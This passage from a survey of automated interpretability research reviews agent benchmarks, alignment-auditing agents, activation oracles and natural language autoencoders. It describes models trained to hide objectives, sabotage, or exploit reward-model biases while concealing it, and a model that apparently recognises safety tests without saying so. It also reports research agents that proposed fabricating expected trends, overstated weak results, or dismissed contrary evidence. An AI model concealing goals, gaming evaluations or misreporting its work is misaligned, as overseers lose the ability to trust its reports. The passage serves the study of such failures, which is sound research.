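The overall score is the average of the three. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's feature for Portuguese had an average position of 642.6, compared with 13 for the experts' feature, so its rank score is $100 \times 26/655.6$, or 4.0. It separated the texts perfectly, for a score of 100. Its steered answers had an average rating of 3.55 and the controls got 0, which gives 88.8. Its overall score is 64.2. The experts' feature got 95.0, even though Sol's feature was just as selective and slightly better at steering.

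These are the averages over all 20 tasks, with three runs per agent:

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 |
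| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.6 | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.3 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The agents nearly match the experts on selectivity but reach only about half the experts' steering score. Tan and colleagues describe this as a weakness in causal validation, but the agents had no way to steer Gemma before submitting. They could only measure activity, so they couldn't discover that a promising feature had no effect on the output. The experts' features also came mostly from activity tests, so the agents could have chosen better with that kind of evidence. Still, an agent with a steering tool might do much better.

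The comparison also favours the experts. They checked their features on the same texts that the benchmark later used for scoring, while the agents never saw those texts. The rank score also gives the experts 100 by definition, even though their feature is not always the best one available. For real estate listings, it had a steering score of 39, while two features that agents chose scored 90 and 94. However, GPT-4o judged 32.5% and 52.5% of the answers produced with those two features to be broken or badly repetitive, which the steering score does not measure.

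### Good experiments, wrong conclusions

Some of the agents' failures are harder to excuse, because the agents had the right evidence and misread it. In one run on Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 wrote the same passage about a trip to the bakery in three languages, which is a good experiment because only the language changes. The feature it then submitted had an activity of 3.81 on the Portuguese version, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English. A feature that responds more to English than to Portuguese can't be a Portuguese feature. The submitted feature scored 13.9 overall and had no steering effect. Kimi K3 ran much the same comparison and found the experts' feature, which had an activity of 26.33 on Portuguese, 1.80 on Spanish and zero on English.

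Opus 5 can read such results correctly. While looking for a cat feature, it found a candidate whose activity was 32.9 on a sentence about a cat, but also 44.0 on "Copycat killer" and 24.5 on "Catalytic converter". It concluded that the candidate detects the letters "cat", rejected it, and chose the experts' feature.

GLM-5.2 made a mistake like the one on Portuguese when it looked for a feature that represents clinical symptoms. As a control, it wrote a patient history with no symptoms, about a married accountant who does not smoke. Its chosen feature had an activity of 70.25 on this text, but GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible in its report. The feature seems to respond to the format of clinical notes. When the evaluator steered Gemma with the feature and asked it to introduce itself in two sentences, Gemma wrote that it was a 32-year-old male with a history of hypertension and type 2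 diabetes.

Searching more did not reliably help. Kimi K3 came first while writing an average of 39 texts and testing 32 features per task, compared with 115 texts for GPT-5.6 Sol and 80 tested features for Opus 5. In 21 of Claude Sonnet 5's 60 runs, the experts' feature appeared in its search results, but it never tested that feature directly. HyVE's agents failed mainly by planning uninformative tests. Some agents in this comparison planned informative tests but drew the wrong conclusion from them, which is more worrying for anyone who reads only the final report.

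### Looking for planted flaws

For safety, the most useful investigation would find a flaw nobody has described in advance. Researchers can test whether investigators are able to do this by planting a flaw in a model. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model.

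*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) describes three AI agents built for this kind of work. The first, an investigator, can chat with the target model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It uncovered a hidden goal, but not reliably. An unofficial summary of the work puts its success rate at 13%. The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The third holds hundreds of conversations with the target model in parallel, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours.

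When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they know the correct answer, which they don't when investigating an ordinary model. But a correct answer doesn't show that the interpretability tools helped, because an agent that can also talk to the target model may learn enough from the conversation. Claude Code took a similar shortcut when it inferred what some circuits did from their example inputs and outputs. To find out which tools are worth using, Anthropic later released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, and built an agent whose tools researchers can change between runs. Such tools now include natural language autoencoders, which are models that translate internal activity into words.

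*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested the auditing methods that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is a good result, but the test was small and fairly easy. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and the agent did not work alone.

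### What daily use looks like

Ordinary research often lacks the clear task and endpoint that benchmarks give an agent. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes several months of using agents for interpretability research. It is a company's own account and has no controlled comparisons, but it is unusually open about what went wrong.

Goodfire gave an early version of its Scribe agent a model of DNA, an SAE, and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features related to known biology. Scribe found one that is active on ribosomal RNA. The finding was easy to check because Goodfire's researchers and their collaborators had already reported the same feature in a paper.

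The company's main practical lesson was to give agents a notebook, a programming session that keeps its variables and loaded models between steps. An agent that runs separate scripts may wait several minutes for a model to load, hit a trivial error, and have to load everything again. SAIA can reuse variables from earlier experiments, which addresses a related problem.

The harder problem was that the agents were too optimistic. Goodfire describes three forms of this:

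- Agents took shortcuts. One that could not download a dataset proposed to draw the trend it expected to find.
- They presented weak results as good ones, for example by describing an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal".
- They mistook bugs for breakthroughs, and accepted an accuracy of 100% without suspicion.

A coding agent can run tests to check whether its code works. Research has no equivalent, so a research agent has to judge when an experiment is finished and whether a surprising result is real. Goodfire found that a second model reviewing the first one's work could catch some errors. Goodfire also expected many of the bad habits to disappear as models improved, but GLM-5.2's report on clinical symptoms, a year later, contains the same kind of mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model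 is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Optimistic reporting is one way this could happen.

Agents also had advantages. Several could work on one question in parallel, and agreement between them counted as a kind of replication. They knew enough biology to recognise TAA, TAG and TGA immediately as the sequences that tell a cell to stop building a protein. The quality of their proposals for follow-up experiments also surprised Goodfire. Proposing sensible follow-ups to a question someone else has chosen is useful, but deciding which questions are worth asking takes a different kind of judgement.

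### Choosing a method when the goal is fixed

The strongest evidence that agents can direct their own research comes from outside interpretability. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model, and shared their results for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

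$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction across several benchmarks, which is zero if the score on any benchmark does not improve.

The leading method for each of the ten problems also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. When 28 experienced safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of the problems, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

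Another of their experiments compared 30 runs that started from an idea written by a human researcher with 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. The two groups performed about equally well, so on these problems the agents did not need a person to tell them which approach to try. They didn't explore a very wide range of approaches, though. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed the same technique from the literature.

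People had already made the most important choices, including which failures to study, which benchmarks represent them, and what must not get worse. Both the agents' success and their side effects depended on these measurements. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of them. The check meant to protect general ability passed these methods because it reliably catches only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of case studies from Arcadia Impact, similarly finds that models often misunderstand the spirit of the task when a metric is used in place of a research question.

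Interpretability has no measure as dependable as those benchmarks. An agent that spends 48 hours improving a feature's detection score could easily end up with a description that suits the scoring model, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent did. But the result from August suggests that agents would be good at problems with a reliable score, such as finding a smaller circuit that passes a fixed set of faithfulness tests.

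### Choosing what is worth studying

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more directly by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and comparing their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

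The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, or about 55 pairs, where guessing would get 46. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would agree on 77%. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was barely above chance. Nearly all the other models were within the range that guessing would produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

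Some of the models' errors have little to do with the quality of the research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told the human researchers not to focus on this. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall agreement was 60%, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but an agent choosing among several ideas for investigating one problem has to make this kind of comparison.

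The human judgments are also a weak standard. Before discussion and filtering, two researchers comparing proposals for the same question agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because the difference seemed clear. For most choices between proposals, there may be no expert consensus for a model to match. Nobody carried out the proposed research either, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could sometimes have been right.

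The two studies from August are compatible. When a trustworthy score exists, agents can try 150 ideas and keep the best. Without one, they have to recognise a good idea before testing it, and TASTE suggests they are still bad at this. Researchers choosing what to study in interpretability usually have no such score. They have to judge whether a strange feature is worth a week of work, or whether the MLP layers that Wang and colleagues set aside matter more than another attention head.

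Neither study tested this on interpretability. TASTE covers safety research in general, and Chen and colleagues' agents changed how models behave but didn't have to explain them. In nearly all the interpretability experiments, a person supplied the neuron, concept, circuit or suspicion of a hidden flaw. Scribe's instruction to find interesting features gave the agent the most freedom, and Goodfire recognised its best result because people had already found the same feature.

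## Can a model be trained to translate internal activity into words?

Interpretability agents usually examine a target model's internal activity through tools such as SAEs. Another approach trains an interpreter model to read that activity directly. The interpreter receives an activation (the residual stream vector at one layer and one token) and writes about it in ordinary language.

### Answering questions about activations

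LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. Training a model to do this requires activations with known contents. Pan and colleagues used invented conversations in which a system prompt told the target model how to behave, for example to act like a pirate. They recorded activations from these conversations and trained a second model, the decoder, to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?", whose correct answers were known from the system prompt.

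Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a broader mixture of about a million examples. Besides Pan and colleagues' data, it included yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. It also included a task that needs no labels, which is to predict up to 20 tokens of the text before or after a run of activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, a program adds an activation $v$ to the oracle's own activity $h$:

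$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The rescaling makes the added vector as long as the one already there, so activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength.

The oracles did well on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It still failed on most attempts, but the word appeared nowhere in the prompts, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model.

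Predictive Concept Decoders (Huang and colleagues, 2025) must pass the activation through a sparse set of learned concepts before answering, which ties each answer to something in the activation, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Like activation oracles, the decoders are also trained to recover nearby text.

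The need for labelled data limits all of these models. Researchers can only label an activation when they know what it should contain, usually because they put that information in the prompt. They can't label the answer to "Why is the model about to reply in Russian?" until they know it, so the decoder has to generalise from easy questions to the ones researchers need answered.

Training a decoder to predict nearby text requires no labels, but a decoder that can recover the surrounding text can answer many questions from it without reading anything the target model has worked out. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles performed at or near chance on three tasks where text inversion could not help. Asked to predict the answer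 to an arithmetic problem before the target model wrote it, an oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. A blog post on the same work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports an AUC of 0.55 for predicting which of two answers the model was about to give.

The question can also suggest an answer. For example, an oracle asked whether the target model has inferred that its user speaks Russian can say yes because that sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the questions shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

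### Training without labels

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic released in May 2026, need no questions and hardly any labels. The idea resembles an SAE, but an NLA rewrites the activation as a few short paragraphs of English instead of a sum of features, and then rebuilds the activation from that text. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the explanation and outputs a vector. Training minimises the squared distance between this vector and the original:

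$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbaliser's explanation of it and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. Nobody has to know what the activation contains, because the activation itself is the right answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

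where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Two plain copies of the target model don't train stably, because the verbaliser hasn't been trained on activations in place of words and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries are one model's guesses about another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

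The two parts then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If four explanations lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. A penalty keeps the style close to that of the warm start. The final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the paper. For Gemma 3 27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

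The loss does not require an explanation to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

### Editing an explanation to steer the model

The reconstructor makes it possible to test an explanation by changing it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 finishes the couplet with a line that ends in "rabbit". The explanation at the line break already mentions a rabbit, which suggests that the model plans the rhyme in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$, and added it to the model's activity at the line break:

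$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some of the other completions were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it did work on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

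A vector made from text about mice might just promote the word "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem by leaving the answer out of the edit. A system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions' vectors, it gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector.

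Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief that shaped the choice. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest that because the steering vector comes from the edited words, adding it may simply work like telling the model in its prompt that even numbers are penalised. If so, the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

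### The Russian replies

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the explanations referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly named the language the model would answer in and almost never any other foreign language.

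This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They looked for such data and found it. This is probably the best example of an NLA helping to fix a real problem, since nobody had planted the faulty data.

However, the NLA may not have been necessary. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, described the behaviour to two older Claude models that could not have read the NLA paper, and asked for the five most likely causes. Opus 4.1 named the right cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. Results were similar or better for three other cases from the NLA paper. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Still, getting a list of guesses from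 a language model takes far fewer resources than an NLA, so it is the obvious baseline for any claim that a tool generates new hypotheses.

### Unspoken awareness of a test

Anthropic uses NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test without saying so. Such a model may behave better in the test than it would in real use. In one simulated scenario, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and did not. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation of its internal activity included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

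To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted it as a case of awareness if any explanation referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% for a test of destructive coding, compared with less than 1% for real conversations.

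Nobody can directly observe whether the model recognises a test, so the researchers checked the measure by changing things that should affect that recognition. Steering towards or against test awareness moved the measure in the expected direction, and making the prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. The measure is only useful for comparisons, because the rule about 50 tokens is arbitrary. On the blackmail test, it even showed less awareness than the model stated openly.

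Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to these changes in the same way. The objection is fair and matters in practice, because a model that recognises a test might behave differently in real use, while one that merely registers an odd prompt may not.

### The auditing benchmark

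In the most demanding test, agents had to find a model's hidden motive. The target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from Anthropic's earlier work on hidden objectives. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score responses during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because the fictional study says reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An agent wins only if it establishes that the target model knows its habits exploit reward-model errors, so listing the habits is not enough.

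The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the target model and use tools. According to Anthropic, it won 12% to 15% of the time when it had an NLA but no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found explanations that referred to known reward-model biases. An SAE trained at the same layer revealed features for particular habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

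The NLA also helped agents that could search all of the training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining data, where the documents about the study were easy to find. It also didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits the agents found.

This is a large improvement over the baseline, though the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also used information that a real auditor would lack when they trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the team's usual choice, mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who knew nothing about the flaw would have to try several layers, training a new NLA for each.

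### Confabulation

NLA explanations often contain false statements, which researchers call confabulations. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than names, quotations and other details. Even false details were usually related to the subject. A statement was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore recommend reading for repeated themes instead of trusting individual statements. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

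These findings cover only statements about the input text, which anyone can check. Statements that the model is trying to mislead a grader matter far more and are much harder to check, and nobody knows whether they are wrong more often or less often than statements about the text.

Šekrst and Geld explain why good reconstruction doesn't show that an explanation is correct. Suppose an explanation says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. If someone replaced the second claim, about what the state does, with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed vector. A description can therefore identify the right activation and be wrong about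 its role.

An experiment by Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, suggests that this happens even with simple facts. Dingeto took a public NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B and changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. If $\tilde r$ is the quality of the reconstruction, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect, the effect of changing claim $c$ is

$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

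where $z_{\neg c}$ is the altered explanation. The explanations reconstructed well overall, with $\tilde r = 0.84$. But only 2.1% of 1,517 claims made a difference of more than 0.05. The test is insensitive, and in a control it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. A crude correction for that would raise 2.1% to about 7.5%, so most of the specific claims would still contribute very little.

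Masking the content words ruined the reconstruction, while paraphrasing did not, so the score seems to depend on the gist. Dingeto also found that the activations held much less information about specific facts than about the general subject, which may explain confabulation. The warm start trains the verbaliser to write detailed summaries, and when the activation doesn't contain the details, the verbaliser supplies likely ones.

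Worse, the two parts may develop a private code, in which a false phrase gives the reconstructor information that a human reader would never guess. In small artificial models with known contents, Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs. A reconstructor trained separately could not use most of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in the Claude NLAs, where paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. Private codes are a known risk of the method, but there is no good evidence that they affect current NLAs for large models.

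### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation that gives the reason for a behaviour should help someone predict when the behaviour will change. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, searches ordinary conversations for odd responses and tests changes to the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min". After the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

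Another model then had to predict whether such a change would affect the behaviour. It saw the conversation and the proposed change, and could consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. These are the AUC scores for Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Tool | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
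| NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and the NLA made Gemini much worse. The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA stated the causal link between them for only three of the 479 changes that affected the behaviour. Some explanations were misleading. For example, Gemma copied the video channel name "xqc" from an unrelated tool's default value. The explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predicting model wrongly concluded that the default value did not matter.

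Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, so the assessment isn't independent, though its findings are unfavourable. They also help explain the better results on the auditing benchmark. A planted motive is an idea that appears nowhere in the conversation, so it stands out in the explanations, whereas the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the predicting model already has. However, the test excluded steering and patching, because intervening would come close to running the experiment the model was supposed to predict.

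More training of the same kind may not fix this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 training steps. Scores on every test rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at revealing the method behind a maths answer and the period in which a book was written. They also got no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

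Other faults are easier to reduce. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training stage in which Claude rewarded true statements and penalised false ones, which made the explanations substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training instead, the explanations became vague. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes training on preferences to make descriptions more complete and accurate.

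Using an NLA on long texts also takes a lot of compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text, so that one explanation covers all of it. This made it easier to detect that the model had invented a fact, because signs of the invention persist over several tokens, but harder to find a secret word that shows up mainly at one position.

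### Contents without a mechanism

NLAs automate the description step and remove much of the preparation, such as collecting texts that activate a feature or choosing a contrasting prompt. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave SAE features directly to Gemma's verbaliser and sometimes got reasonable labels, though they don't know why this works.

However, an explanation covers one activation and does not show how the model computed it. For the last token of an IOI sentence, an NLA's explanation might be that the model predicts "Mary". That would not reveal that the S-inhibition heads, relying mainly on position, had turned the name movers' attention away from "John". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs cannot currently show how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model uses.

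This may be enough for many safety decisions. A developer who learns that a model is trying to mislead its grader can act on that without knowing which attention heads are involved, and the team that found the malformed training data didn't need to identify a circuit. NLAs also run on frontier models today. Their mistakes matter less if people use them only to decide where to look and then check the answer by other means.

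Šekrst and Geld point out that researchers know the true motive of a model they have trained to deceive, but not that of a production model, so this check may be unavailable where it matters most. They suggest using steering to test what an explanation predicts, but this doesn't help when an NLA misses something entirely. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and each NLA normally reads a single layer. A verbaliser may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden backdoor, which may be unable to state its trigger even when mechanistic methods can detect it. A set of harmless explanations is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

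NLAs are useful for finding leads but are not a substitute for reverse-engineering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose training future verbalisers to predict the results of patching experiments as well. A program can generate many of these results without human-written labels, so this could be a practical way to teach verbalisers about causes.

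## How can people check what an automated interpreter reports?

An automated interpreter produces a statement such as "this head copies the recipient's name", and someone has to decide whether to believe it. Comparing its wording with a known correct explanation isn't enough, because two correct statements can differ in wording and level of detail. Ordinary models also have no known correct explanation to compare with. Models with known circuits, like those in InterpBench, have one, but they are tiny. Automatic scores for feature descriptions change with the choice of test texts. People can't check everything themselves either. In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), experts needed an average of 2.2 hours to evaluate each interpretability project, because they also had to rerun the code. At that rate, one person would need more than a year of full-time work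 to evaluate a thousand projects.

### Published circuits as an answer key

When there is no answer key, an interpreter's explanation of a circuit can be compared with one that people have already worked out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) gave an agent six circuits that people had explained, to see whether it would reach the same explanations. Two were for indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The others were for Greater-Than, completing acronyms, recalling the colour of an object, and tracking which box contains what. The circuits had between 8 and 64 components.

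The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. It received the list of components and 20 prompts, and studied one component at a time. It could look at attention patterns, run activation patching, and use the logit lens, which shows the tokens that a component's output promotes. In each round it analysed the latest results, wrote several competing hypotheses and planned new experiments. Once every component had a description, Claude grouped the components that seemed to do the same job. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 each time it analysed a component.

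Three measures compared the results with the published ones:

- Component descriptions. GPT-5 reads the agent's description of a component and picks the closest of the human descriptions for that circuit. The score is the share of correct picks.
- Group descriptions. GPT-5 does the same with the agent's description of each group.
- Grouping. A program pairs the agent's groups with the human ones as favourably as possible, then counts the components that ended up in the right group. The descriptions play no part.

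The agent did fairly well on these measures but rarely matched the experts completely. A much simpler, one-pass system did about as well. It gave Claude the results of standard experiments on ten prompts, and Claude described each component without requesting further experiments. Letting the agent choose its own experiments brought no consistent gain.

The measures may be too coarse to show a difference. GPT-5 has to choose one of the human descriptions, so the agent's description only needs to be closer to the right one than to the others. Greater-Than has only two options. In one run on IOI, the agent concluded that head 9.9 identifies the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name. This is clearly closest to the "name mover" description, but it attributes to the head a function that the S-inhibition heads perform.

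Haklay and colleagues also note that scoring the final answer doesn't measure how well the research was done. For example, their agent wrote a sentence about a company and a client to test whether one head depended on human names. The one-pass system could not run such a test.

### Wrong keys and remembered answers

In some cases where the agent disagreed with the published explanation, the explanation was wrong. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 examples of general text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent graded against the published label would have lost marks for correctly questioning it.

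The box-tracking circuit had a similar problem. Its largest group contains 40 "value fetcher" heads, which should attend to the object in the correct box and copy it. On 500 examples, some did so about 90% of the time. But head 14.13 attended most to the correct object in only 2% of cases, and head 24.5 promoted a wrong object most strongly in 66% of cases.

Agreement with a published explanation can be misleading too, because the paper may have been in the interpreter's training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run experiments, it correctly named all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads. GPT-5, which served as the judge, could also recall parts of the circuit. This recall would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, most of its descriptions avoided the paper's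 terms, and its answers still contained mistakes.

Claude did not recognise the box-tracking circuit, but after seeing a single example sentence, it guessed a procedure much like the published one. A model can therefore guess well even when it has not memorised the paper, especially if the task is simple enough to have attracted researchers.

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments at all, the researchers corrupted the results before it saw them. If $r$ is a list of results, such as the probability of each token, and $\pi(r)$ is the same list in random order, Claude received

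$$(1-\alpha)\,r + \alpha\,\pi(r)$$

for values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Accuracy on IOI fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so Claude was not relying on memory alone. Below that, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that Claude remembered the answer or that it saw through the noise. The second seems quite possible. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and shuffling moves that 0.9 to an unrelated word. At $\alpha = 0.6$, "Mary" still has 0.36 and the other word has 0.54, but only one of them is a name from the sentence.

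### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a check that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output.

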